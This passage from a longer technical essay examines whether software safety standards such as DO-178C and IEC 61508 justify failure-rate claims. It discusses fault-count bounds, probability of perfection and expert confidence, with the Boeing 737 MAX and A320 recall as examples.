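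Rushby applies the same reasoning to aircraft, whose software has historically doubled in size every two years. If the fault density stays constant for a given method, he expects the number of failure conditions caused by software to grow exponentially. At that pace, programs grow more than tenfold in seven years, which would cancel the full gain the tables assume from one SIL. He adds that safety can still improve if the software replaces something worse. The levels in DO-178C and the SILs in IEC 61508 don't depend on program size, so an assessor would at least have to correct for size to infer a failure rate from a level.

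### Where the factor of ten comes from

Thomas asks in his talk whether it makes sense to separate levels by a single factor of ten, and whether anyone knows enough about how development methods affect failure rates to do so. The bands divide the targets for safety functions, and IEC mentions no measurements that link the bands to development methods.

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) write in *Software safety* that good tools and methods do not necessarily lead to the required failure rate, a problem they call an inductive gap. They quote their York colleague John McDermid, who concluded in 2001 that the evidence doesn't support the assumption that processes for higher integrity levels produce software with lower failure rates. He said his assessment wasn't conclusive.

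Habli and colleagues think the problem comes from two kinds of uncertainty. A failure target concerns chance, such as whether the next demand will reach a fault, while compliance with a process concerns knowledge, such as whether the reviewers have overlooked a fault. To justify a failure target by following a process, a developer has to show that the remaining doubt is small enough for the target, a step the standards leave out.

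Their remedy is an explicit argument about the product. For the vessel, the developer would have to argue that the program commands the valve to close at every pressure from 2.6 bar upwards, and say which test results or proofs support this and why they are enough. Writing this argument would probably expose the mistake about absolute pressure, because somebody has to say what "2.6 bar" means. The argument also makes a good process useful, since people can trust the test results of a team that records what it tested. But it doesn't produce a failure rate either, so whether the confidence it provides is "commensurate" with one failure in 1,000 demands is still a matter of judgement.

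### Thomas's proposal to abandon SILs

Thomas concluded that SILs are harmful and that engineers should abandon them. He argues that developers can't demonstrate the failure-rate targets. He estimates that even heroic testing is unlikely to show a rate better than one failure in 10,000 hours at 99% confidence, while SIL 1 starts at one in 100,000 hours. Developers therefore aim to satisfy the standard's recommendations instead, and their attention moves from how the system behaves to how they built it. He sees little correlation between process properties and safety.

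Thomas also argues against reserving strong methods for higher SILs. If avoiding errors makes software cheaper, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued in 1972, then a team should use the best methods at every SIL. Thomas cites a collection of several projects that had fewer defects and lower costs, though it is on a website that promotes SPARK.

In place of SILs, he would require a formal specification for every safety system and a programming language with a formal definition. He would accept only an independently reviewed proof or statistically valid testing as evidence, and the main stakeholders would have to agree on any compromise, including who pays if there is an accident. He also wanted regulators to raise the permitted failure rates, arguing that systems rarely meet the current ones and most failures don't cause accidents.

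His argument about targets is strong for functions that work continuously but weaker for functions that act on demand, where testers do demonstrate probabilities such as the one in 1,000 required at Sizewell B. The C-130J comparison was the main evidence for his argument that higher levels bring no benefit, and it no longer supports that argument. Still, nobody has shown a benefit, which is a good reason to stop claiming failure rates but not to stop doing the more rigorous work those levels require. His alternative would also keep a numerical requirement for any system whose developers rely on testing, because statistical testing needs a target.

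*Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007), which Thomas co-edited for a committee of the US National Research Council, recommended that developers state explicit claims about each system's dependability and support them with evidence. The committee considered a rigorous process essential for keeping that evidence trustworthy, but not sufficient on its own. This is close to what Habli and colleagues proposed three years later. The committee also complained that there was too little data on software failures and on how well different development approaches work.

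### The argument behind DO-178C

The best defense of process standards may be that they never guaranteed a failure rate. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tested this for aviation in *Explicate '78* by reconstructing the reasoning that DO-178C leaves unstated. They worked level by level, kept to the wording of the standard and speculated as little as possible about reasons the text doesn't give.

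At Level D, the lowest level with any objectives, the conclusion is that the software "performs its intended function at acceptable level of safety". This rests on two premises about correctness, that the developers' high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements they received and that the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. The step from correctness to safety depends on the assumption that a separate safety process has put everything necessary into the system requirements and reviews any requirement the software developers add.

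A second argument, the confidence argument, addresses whether to believe the main one. It covers planning, configuration management (tracking and controlling versions), quality assurance and whether the checking is adequate. It also includes the objectives for detailed low-level requirements at Level C and the additional independent checks at Levels B and A. Much of what the higher levels add therefore supports confidence in the main claim, which hardly changes between levels.

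This partly resolves Rushby's conundrum. A regulator who wants to be surer about software that could destroy an aircraft than about software that could inconvenience its crew has good reason to ask for more evidence, without assuming that the evidence lowers the failure rate. Graydon, in *Uncertainty and Confidence in Safety Logic*, distinguishes the confidence that a level demands from the confidence that the resulting evidence justifies. Because the same label is used for both, it is easy to assume that the evidence justifies as much confidence as the hazard requires.

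Holloway and Graydon couldn't establish that more rigor brings fewer failures. In many places neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why a set of objectives is enough, so they had to add a trivial step stating that meeting the objectives is sufficient. For example, at Level D developers must show that the high-level requirements are compliant, accurate, consistent and traceable. From Level C they must also show that the requirements are verifiable, and at Level B that they are compatible with the target computer. The standard doesn't explain why Level D software can do without these two checks. The committee that wrote DO-178C agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but agreed little about why, and least of all about which objectives belong to which level. This disagreement would be hard to explain if the members had been working from a known relation between objectives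 and failure rates.

Holloway and Graydon also declined to quantify the strength of the argument, because that would have meant speculating about how effective each activity is. They judge the main arguments generally adequate in the abstract, given the assumption about the safety process, but say that a more definite judgment depends on the details of an actual project. They think this may justify the FAA's practice of approving software only as part of specific products.

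Process standards may also improve safety in ways that have little to do with the number of objectives. Graydon and Holloway report two suggestions from a workshop on how to assess standards. A standard may teach developers good practice or keep out incompetent ones, and it may give certifiers the power to refuse a bad system. The C program that Daniels analysed is an example of the second. The certification side could reject it only after somebody had compared it with a list of requirements, and an inexperienced supplier lost the work. This benefits safety, although it doesn't show how often the replacement fails.

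### What the airliner record supports

Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error. Software had also made flying much safer. Accidents in which disoriented crews flew a working aircraft into the ground had once caused half of all aviation deaths, and systems that warn pilots of rising ground had largely eliminated them.

He offers several explanations for the good record besides DO-178B. Investigators examine every accident and incident, and their findings inform later standards. Airliners are similar to one another and change slowly. Relatively few companies build the systems, most of them have long experience, and Boeing and Airbus used to supervise them closely. He worried that this was changing as firms outsourced development to places without the same safety culture. He concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the approach works or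 why it works.

Rushby counts one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software was involved. He reasons that this software must have had far fewer than a billion hours of operation, so the failure rate of recent software may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Littlewood used accident statistics to estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁸ for critical computer systems. Neither figure shows whether Level A software meets its target. Both are higher than 10⁻⁹, but that target applies to a single catastrophic condition, whereas Rushby's rate covers many functions and events that fell short of catastrophe.

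The record lacks the comparison needed to show whether more rigor brings fewer failures. That would require separate failure rates for Level A, B and C software, and ideally rates for similar software developed without the standard. Graydon and Holloway call the argument from history unconvincing for related reasons. Compliance and safe operation may both result from a third factor, such as careful developers, and some of the workshop's participants thought the best teams would still build safe systems without any standard. Assessors also differ in strictness, and a standard that worked for older aircraft might work less well for more complex ones.

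### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two later crashes ended the record that Rushby described. A Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a software function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was meant to act when the wing met the air at too steep an angle, but a false sensor reading triggered it.

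In its October 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed among the contributing factors that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that this sensor had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. The fault in MCAS was in its requirements, because the program acted on the reading as its designers intended. The correction confirms this, since the version the FAA approved in November 2020 compares two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

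The classification of the hazard was also wrong. According to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise and counter it. Boeing had simulated such an activation, but without the false sensor reading that would cause it in service, so the test pilots didn't face the other warnings that the reading would set off. The Indonesian investigators found that, because of such assumptions, relying on one sensor had seemed acceptable and had met the certification requirements. The rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition.

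More rigor in developing the software would hardly have helped. A major condition calls for Level C, and developing the same function to Level A would have added nine objectives under DO-178C, all meant to show more convincingly that the code met the same requirements. A correct classification would have helped because of the ban on single failures and the search for other causes, not because of the additional software objectives. *Explicate ’78*, published in January 2018, the year of the Lion Air crash, had named the assignment of levels and the quality of system requirements as the two things that DO-178C relies on but does not check.

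One piece of software on the 737 MAX did fail to meet its requirements. It was supposed to alert the crew when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had noticed this in 2017, some months after deliveries began. The Indonesian report lists the missing alert among the contributing factors, because a working alert might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. Daniels and Tudor's claim that no passenger aircraft has been lost because its software failed to implement its requirements is still defensible, since the missing alert didn't push the nose down, but it needs this qualification.

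### The A320 recall

On 28 November 2025, EASA issued an emergency directive for the Airbus A320 family after one aircraft pitched down without a command. The autopilot stayed on and the aircraft lost little height. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in one of the computers that control the elevators and ailerons as a possible contributing factor. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. Airlines had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. Airbus said the same day that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and that a significant number of aircraft in service were affected. Most of them were to be fixed by returning to an earlier software version.

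The A320 case is harder to classify than the 737 MAX. Radiation flips bits in a computer's memory at random. But if one version of the software lets a corrupted value reach the elevators and an earlier version doesn't, the weakness is systematic, and every aircraft with the newer version has it. The mistake could be in the requirements, if they didn't specify protection for that value, or in the design or code, if they did but the program lacked it. Neither EASA's directive nor Airbus's announcement establishes which, or points to an error in the assigned level. A failure that could break up an aircraft belongs at Level A in any case.

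The recall counts against the simplest version of the argument that more rigor lowers failure rates. If the newer software was developed to the same level as the older one, the level can't explain why only one was vulnerable. The recall also shows the value of investigating incidents and fixing the fleet, which happen outside the software standard. Investigators traced a single incident without a crash to a weakness across the fleet, and airlines removed the weakness within days.

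### How one could test a standard

According to Graydon and Holloway, developers who rely on a standard without knowing whether it works are running an unplanned experiment, in which they build the software and find out later whether it was safe. The two held their workshop in May 2014 to plan a proper experiment, and later published a longer account of the discussion (Graydon and Holloway, 2015).

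They first had to decide what "works" means. A standard could work by putting a limit on the uncertainty in a safety claim, by preventing mistakes known to cause accidents, by making developers more competent or by strengthening certifiers. The first meaning matters most when deciding whether to use a system, but they think too little is currently known to say whether any standard works in that sense. The others are easier to test but less informative. For instance, a standard that prevents known mistakes may do little for new technology that fails in new ways.

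Researchers also have to choose whether to study the standard as written or as people apply it. Developers can meet the same objectives in different ways, and Graydon and Holloway think the effect of each common "recipe" might be as interesting as that of the standard itself. They found that historical data is hard to get because companies treat it as confidential, and that it is hard to recruit developers who resemble those who build real safety systems.

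Measuring dangerous failures directly would take too long. If software at one level fails once in 10 million hours and at the next once in 100 million, researchers would need about a billion hours of operation at the higher level to see ten failures. They could test the earlier premises much sooner by counting the faults that reviewers and testers find at each level, and those that users report afterwards. The companies already have many of these records, but Rushby notes that they don't publish them, so outsiders learn about a fault only when it causes an incident that somebody investigates.

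## Reading a level as the chance that no dangerous fault remains

Counting faults at each level, as Graydon and Holloway's workshop discussed, could show that stricter development leaves fewer of them. An engineer who has to defend a failure target would still need a way to get from faults to a failure rate. Several researchers, many of them at City University in London, have worked out ways to do this. They accept that a list of methods doesn't directly give a failure rate. But good methods can justify a belief about how many dangerous faults a program still contains, or whether it contains any, and fairly simple mathematics converts that belief into a failure rate.

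### A bound from the number of faults

In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard, a London safety consultancy, start from how testing affects different faults. A fault that causes frequent failures is soon found and fixed. A fault that hardly ever causes a failure may stay in the program for years, but it does little harm. The most harmful fault to be left with has a failure rate somewhere in between.

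Suppose a fault causes λ failures per hour on average. The chance that it stays hidden through T hours of testing is e^(−λT). If it does, it goes on causing λ failures per hour, so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the program's failure rate after the test. This is largest when λ = 1/T, where it equals 1/(eT). After 1,000 hours of testing, the worst case is therefore a fault with a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, which adds 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. A fault with a rate of 10⁻² adds less than 10⁻⁶, because the testers have almost certainly found it, and a fault with a rate of 10⁻⁴ adds about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

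No fault can add more than 1/(eT), so N faults add at most N/(eT). If engineers see d failures from a fault before correcting it, the limit becomes Nd/(eT). Bishop says d is normally 1 during development and usually much larger once the software is in service. Bishop (2002) gives the same limit for programs that act on demand, with T counted in tests. If the vessel's shutdown program has one dangerous fault when testing starts, its average failure probability after 1,000 realistic test demands is at most about 3.7 × 10⁻⁴.

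The formula doesn't use any observed failures, so an estimate of N on the day of release is enough to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate at any later date. However, the limit applies to an average, and a particular program can exceed it. If a program has a single fault of the worst kind, there is a 37% chance that the fault survives the test, and the program then fails at a rate of 1/T, nearly three times the limit. Otherwise the fault is gone and the rate is zero.

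The derivation assumes that the operational profile doesn't change, that engineers correct each fault when it causes a failure, and that a correction doesn't affect other faults. Bishop and Bloomfield argue that bad corrections matter little in the long run, because a fault introduced by a repair is soon subject to nearly the same limit as the fault it replaced. Changes in the operational profile are a bigger problem, because when a plant first uses a part of the program, T is effectively zero for the faults there and the failure rate can jump.

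In one experiment used to test the limit, three programs written for the same task contained 31 distinct faults between them, and most of the times between failures were longer than the theory's minimum. The theory also agreed reasonably well with field data from telephone exchanges and other systems, except when new installations seemed to bring new conditions. But the 31 faults were counted afterwards, and the field comparisons took N, the number of faults, to be about one and a half times the number already found. These results support the formula, but they don't show that anyone can estimate N before release.

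The limit usually overstates the true failure rate by less than a factor of ten. If the faults' failure rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the limit is at most about four times the true rate. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield later derived a less pessimistic limit for programs whose faults have log-normally distributed failure rates.

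### The faults each SIL allows

In *SILs and Software*, Bishop used the bound to calculate how many dangerous faults a program may contain and still meet a SIL. For the dangerous failure rate to stay below λ, the upper edge of the band, the number of dangerous faults N must be no more than eλT, where T is the testing time. He assumed that every fault is corrected immediately and that testing lasts 10,000 hours, since tests of a finished system rarely last longer.

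| SIL | Highest dangerous failure rate per hour | Dangerous faults allowed at the start of testing, on average | Required chance that there are none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.27 | 72.8% |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0027 | 99.73% |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.00027 | 99.97% |

The figure of 0.27 faults is an average over the programs that a development process might produce. For example, 27 programs in 100 might contain one dangerous fault and the other 73 none. The last column assumes, as in this example, that no program has more than one. If some have several, the chance of having none is higher than the column shows.

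The table defines "SIL 3 software" in terms of both development and failure rates. The software is SIL 3 if its development justifies 99.73% confidence that it contains no dangerous fault and it then goes through 10,000 hours of realistic testing. By the 3/p rule, showing the same failure rate from failure-free operation alone takes 30 million hours. The confidence from development therefore reduces the testing needed by a factor of about 3,000, so the SIL 3 claim depends on whether the 99.73% is justified.

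Bishop suggested that, in the most extreme case, the standard could replace its lists of methods with targets like these and leave developers to show that their methods meet them. Each step up in SIL would then require ten times fewer dangerous faults, or a thousand times fewer from SIL 1 to SIL 4. He thinks this partly justifies the extra rigor at higher levels, but concedes that it isn't easy to say how much the extra methods reduce the number of faults.

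### A project that followed the SIL 1 process

Bishop tried the theory on a real, unnamed project. The developers followed a SIL 1-compliant process and wrote 200,000 lines of new code. They found 800 faults, or four per 1,000 lines, and 25 of these were dangerous. From the trend in fault discoveries, Bishop and his colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 faults remained when the final testing began. Because about 3% of the earlier faults had been dangerous, they estimated that one or two of the remaining faults were too.

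The final testing lasted 1,060 hours. With N = 2, the bound gives an average of at least 2.718 × 1,060 / 2, or about 1,440 hours, between dangerous failures. With N = 1, it gives at least 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours. The project's process had met SIL 1, but the failure rate Bishop could predict was 35 to 70 times too high. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because other safeguards would prevent most accidents after a dangerous failure.

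The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours and showed seven faults, none of which caused a dangerous failure. That is one fault in about 430 hours, against a predicted minimum of 72 to 144 hours for faults of all kinds, so that prediction was conservative. The record is less informative about dangerous failures. If they came every 1,440 hours on average, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours. At 95% confidence, the record shows only that the average is at least 1,000 hours.

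More testing would lower the bound, but slowly. With one or two dangerous faults, the developers would need 37,000 to 74,000 hours of testing, or four to eight years on one machine, to bring the bound down to 10⁻⁵ per hour. A smaller program would help more. Bishop estimates that the same process applied to 10,000 lines would leave about 0.05 dangerous faults, well under the 0.27 that his table allows for SIL 1. But the table is based on 10,000 hours of testing. With this project's 1,060 hours, the allowance falls to about 0.029, so even the small program would narrowly miss SIL 1.

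Bishop also noted that many legitimate safety systems need dangerous failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁵ per hour, which the SIL table doesn't cover. He proposed starting the software bands at 10⁻³. His example would then have qualified for a level, whereas under the existing table it met SIL 1 on paper but its predicted failure rate was too high.

N is the weakest number in the calculation. It came from a trend in fault discoveries, and the share of dangerous faults came from a single project's history. When N is large, later experience can correct the estimate, as the seven faults did here. For the higher SILs, N has to be a small fraction such as 0.0027, which nobody can check by counting the faults in one program. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, concede that the uncertainty grows as the expected number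 falls below one.

### When the expected number is below one

In the same paper, Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what such a fraction implies over a long period. Suppose a program has a 10% chance of containing one dangerous fault and has been tested for T hours. If the fault has failure rate λ, the probability that it stays hidden during the test and then causes a dangerous failure in the next t hours is e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λt)). They take the largest value this can have for each t and multiply it by 10%. This gives the program at least a 97.5% chance of running for another T hours without a dangerous failure, and at least a 90.5% chance of running for another 100T.

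Bishop and Bloomfield compare this with a formula from Littlewood and Strigini that uses only the failure-free test and initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. It gives a 50% chance of surviving another T hours and about 1% for another 100T. The difference between 1% and 90.5% comes entirely from the initial belief that nine such programs in ten are free of dangerous faults. Bishop and Bloomfield admit that it is hard to build a convincing argument for such a belief. They suggest it may be wise to test as if there were one fault, even when engineers strongly believe there is none.

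In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) had already argued that the people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra check as raising the chance that the software has no dangerous defects, rather than as lowering a limit on its failure rate. Bertolino and Strigini call this chance the probability of perfection, meaning the degree of belief that the program contains no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure.

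A perfect program never fails dangerously, however long it runs, so a program's chance of getting through its whole service life without a dangerous failure is at least the probability that it is perfect. A low failure rate gives no such guarantee, as their examples show.

| System | Uses over its life | Failure probability per use | Chance of no failure over its life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor protection, two demands a year for 30 years | 60 | 10⁻³ | 94% |
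| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners for 30 years | 3.6 million | 10⁻⁷ | 70% |
| Critical car system, one million cars for 10 years | 3 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 5% |

Testers can demonstrate a low enough failure probability for the reactor. For the cars, a rate of even one failure in a billion trips makes a failure somewhere in the fleet almost certain, and nobody could demonstrate such a rate before the cars go on sale. A justified 90% belief in perfection would give at least a 90% chance of no failure in each of the three cases.

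Bertolino and Strigini think such a belief can be plausible for very simple, thoroughly checked programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a limit. It can also be plausible for a larger program if the claim covers only a few clearly understood dangerous behaviors and a proof rules them out. They consider it implausible for telephone exchanges or word processors.

They propose estimating the probability from how many similar programs the same company has produced and how many of those turned out to be free of defects. For a claim that rests on formal proof, they would use how often similar proofs have missed a defect. They see no special difficulty in the statistics, but nobody was collecting the data, and most companies have built too few similar programs. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* later addressed the same question, using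 the operating experience of earlier, similar systems as evidence.

### Imperfect, but how bad?

A high probability that a program is perfect gives no information about how badly it would behave if it weren't. Bertolino and Strigini mention the Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed the defect. Testing is therefore useful even when it can't show that a program meets its target, because it limits how badly an imperfect program can behave.

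Rushby combines the two ideas in a formula that applies to a program that acts on demand:

P(fails on a demand) = P(perfect) × P(fails, if perfect) + P(imperfect) × P(fails, if imperfect)

A perfect program doesn't fail, so the first term is zero. The failure probability is then the chance that the program is imperfect multiplied by the chance that an imperfect program fails. Development methods are evidence about the chance of imperfection, and statistical testing is evidence about how often an imperfect program fails. An assessor can multiply cautious upper values for the two chances to get an upper limit on the failure probability.

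Rushby calls a program correct if it meets its written requirements and perfect if it meets the requirements it should have had. The vessel's program with the mistaken pressure limit is correct but imperfect. The probability of imperfection therefore has to include the chance of a faulty requirement, which Rushby considers the main source of flight software failures.

This is one answer to his question of how more evidence of correctness can support a lower failure rate. An assessor who doesn't believe that Level A software is perfect may still consider it more likely to be perfect than Level B software. If so, the higher level raises the probability of perfection, and the formula converts this into a lower failure probability. The answer is coherent, but it doesn't supply a number for any level.

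### Nuclear plants and airliners

According to Rushby, nuclear regulators and aviation authorities use opposite extremes of the formula. Nuclear regulators in effect set the chance that a protection system's software is imperfect to 1, so developers have to show by random testing that it fails on fewer than about one demand in 1,000. If regulators accepted that modest assurance brings the chance of imperfection below one in ten, testers would only need to show a failure probability below one in 100. By the 3/p rule, this takes about 300 failure-free demands instead of 3,000.

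Aviation certification authorities assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the chance of failure given imperfection to 1. The case then depends entirely on the chance of imperfection. If the airliner record did show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for Level A software, that would imply that DO-178B reduces the chance of imperfection to about one program in a billion.

Rushby doesn't believe this, because he estimates that recent aircraft software has a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷ per hour or higher. He also says that manufacturers test whole aircraft so heavily that they have plausibly shown a failure rate below 10⁻³ per hour for imperfect software, although DO-178B gives them no credit for it. Dividing 10⁻⁷ by 10⁻³ gives 10⁻⁴, so he guesses that Level A reduces the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000.

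This is a rare attempt to attach a number to a level, but the number is weakly supported. The 10⁻⁷ is a rough estimate, and the 10⁻³ is a guess about tests whose results nobody has published. He worked backwards from the failure record, so the 10⁻⁴ isn't independent evidence that Level A software fails rarely.

The figure may also be too low. If only one Level A program in 10,000 were imperfect, the industry would need to have produced tens of thousands of them before several faulty ones turned up. One known example is the software involved in the accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) attribute the accident to a poor algorithm for rejecting false readings of the angle at which the wing meets the air. A small number of such cases among, say, a few hundred critical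 programs would put the chance of imperfection nearer to one in 100, but nobody can settle the figure without a count of the programs.

### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

The probability of perfection is most useful where a simple system backs up a complex one. At Sizewell B, either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a claim of perfection. The secondary is hard-wired and much simpler, so such a claim is more plausible for it.

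Littlewood and Rushby show that an assessor may multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would be wrong, because some demands are harder to handle than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely than average to defeat the other. Whether the simple channel contains a fault doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The product already allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. If the complex channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and the simple one has a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in 100,000. Ladkin's two-channel example relies on this reasoning.

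The multiplication works only if the assessor knows both numbers. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, which may depend on each other. For example, if the hazard analysis overlooked some way in which the reactor can overheat, both numbers are too optimistic. Littlewood and Rushby recognise this and show that, under assumptions they find plausible, three estimates are enough for a conservative answer. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later relaxed the requirement on the backup in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, which treats a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

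Rushby suggests a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which a simple monitor checks a complex system against a safety requirement and signals other systems to ignore the complex system's output if it violates that requirement. Engineers could plausibly make the monitor simple enough to justify claiming a useful probability of perfection. They would also have to consider false alarms, since wrongly rejecting a healthy system causes a loss of function.

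### Software that is most likely SIL 2

Assessors who don't claim perfection are still uncertain about the failure probability. Suppose an assessor thinks it 90% likely that the vessel's program fails on three demands in 1,000, and 10% likely that it fails on one in ten. The most likely value is in the middle of the SIL 2 band. But the chance that the program fails on the next demand is 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.013, which is in the SIL 1 band. The plant should use 0.013, because it accounts for the possibility that the most likely value is wrong.

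Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked this out for a more realistic range of beliefs. They described the assessor's belief with a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail towards high failure probabilities. Its spread, σ, represents the assessor's uncertainty, and its mean is e^(1.5σ²) times the most likely value. The table uses their formulas for beliefs with the same most likely value, 0.003. The means of 0.004 and 0.01 are among their examples.

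| Spread (σ) | Most likely failure probability | Mean failure probability | Confidence in SIL 2 or better | Confidence in SIL 1 or better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 99% | almost 100% |
| 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.026 | 42% | 96% |

An assessor who is less than about 67% confident in SIL 2 should therefore expect the program to perform as SIL 1, even though SIL 2 still looks like the most likely level. Under that belief, the program also has an even chance of missing the vessel's target of 0.0067.

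The log-normal distribution is partly a convenience. Reactor safety studies often use it, and Bloomfield and colleagues got similar results with another skewed distribution. Any belief with a longer tail on the bad side has this effect. To check whether real beliefs look like that, Bloomfield's group asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. The experts judged it four times, first after a 20-minute presentation, then after asking for more information, then after seeing the answers to everyone's requests, and finally after discussing the case together.

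Three of the experts doubted the system and gave it a very high failure probability. The others were about 90% confident that it was SIL 2 or better, yet their beliefs implied a failure probability of 0.01, on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The experiment makes lopsided beliefs plausible and shows that experts who have seen the same evidence can disagree widely.

Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that assessors are right to treat a system that is most likely SIL 2 as SIL 1. They report that the assessors of Sizewell B's primary protection system similarly raised its judged failure probability tenfold because they had doubts about how the developers had written the software. If the argument for a level relies mainly on compliance with a process, they suggest deducting at least two levels, so software developed by the SIL 3 methods would support a SIL 1 claim at most. This deduction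 is also a judgment, since they don't derive it from data.

### How much doubt a claim can carry

Experts seldom have a whole distribution in mind and are more likely to say something like "I am 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000". Bloomfield and colleagues ask how high the failure probability could be, given such a statement. Let y be the claimed limit and x the probability that the claim is wrong. In the worst case, the program fails with probability y if the claim is right and on every demand if it is wrong, so the failure probability is (1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

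With y = 0.001 and x = 0.01, the result is about 0.011, so a claim in the SIL 3 band at 99% confidence supports only SIL 1. To be certain of doing better than one failure in 1,000 demands, an expert could claim one in 10,000, but would need 99.91% confidence in that claim. A requirement of one in 100,000 would take more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

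The result also implies that a modest confidence level gives little assurance in the worst case. IEC 61508 requires 70% confidence in a record of past operation. If an expert were 70% confident that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 100, and nothing else were known, the worst-case probability of failure on demand would be 0.307, close to the 0.3 that ONR allows for software without a robust justification.

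This worst case is too harsh for any tested program, since one successful test rules out a program that always fails. If the expert is sure that the true failure probability is at most 100 times the claimed one, about 91% confidence in a claim of one in 10,000 is enough to support a claim of one in 1,000. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this option but think the factor would be hard to defend. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) returns to expert claims and concludes that expert judgment will inevitably continue to play a part.

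Testing can reduce the doubt quickly, because a program with a high failure rate would probably fail early in the tests. In the example with a 10% chance that the program fails on one demand in ten, 50 successful test demands would cut that chance to less than 0.1%. The overall failure probability would drop from 0.013 to about 0.003, which would put the unchanged program in the SIL 2 band. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore suggest a provisional SIL that rises after a period of operation, provided that the risk analysis allows for the greater risk at the start. They also recommend a principle that developers should be as confident in a claim as reasonably practicable, to go with the British principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable.

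### Whose probability is it?

Each of these methods needs a number that expresses somebody's belief. Littlewood and Rushby define the probability of imperfection as the share of programs with a dangerous fault among all those that a given process might have produced for the same task. This gives the number a meaning outside the assessor's head. A single program either contains a dangerous fault or doesn't, so a 99% probability of perfection would otherwise describe only the assessor. But somebody still has to decide which process and which tasks count as the same. An assessor who groups the vessel's program with other simple shutdown programs will get a different share from one who groups it with everything the company has written.

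Ladkin (2005) cites a result of Littlewood and Strigini that testing can't make engineers confident that software will fail less than once in a million hours unless they were already about that confident before the test. He argues that they can't have that earlier confidence, because even the very best practice leaves one fault in every few thousand lines.

The objection is strong for large programs but weaker for small ones, because only dangerous faults count and a short program may have none. If the best practice leaves one fault per 3,000 lines and 3% of faults are dangerous, as in Bishop's project, a 500-line shutdown program would have about a 0.5% chance of containing a dangerous fault. That is low enough for SIL 2 in Bishop's table but not for SIL 3. This assumes that both averages hold for such a small program, and Bishop's 3% comes from one project with 200,000 lines.

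A regulator also needs an answer that doesn't depend on which expert it asks, and the experiment with 12 experts suggests that their answers differ. Better feedback might bring experts closer together, but dangerous faults come to light too rarely to provide it. An expert who claims 99.9% confidence in each of a hundred programs will probably never learn whether 99% would have been more accurate.

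Rushby (2014) argues that researchers can't evaluate standards for the most critical software by measuring whether they reduce faults or failures, because so few appear either way. He proposes that they instead test the theory that standards justify confidence in the absence of faults. In their slides *Evaluating the Assessment of S/W Fault-Freeness*, Littlewood, Rushby and Strigini propose a way to start putting numbers on that confidence. They would ask experts to imagine systems that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C and estimate how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. They would then use Holloway's reconstruction of the standard's argument to combine the estimates for each section into an overall probability.

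The proposal breaks a vague judgment about Level A into smaller ones that experts can discuss and that historical data could partly check, although these would at first still be opinions.

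## What development evidence can show about trained weights

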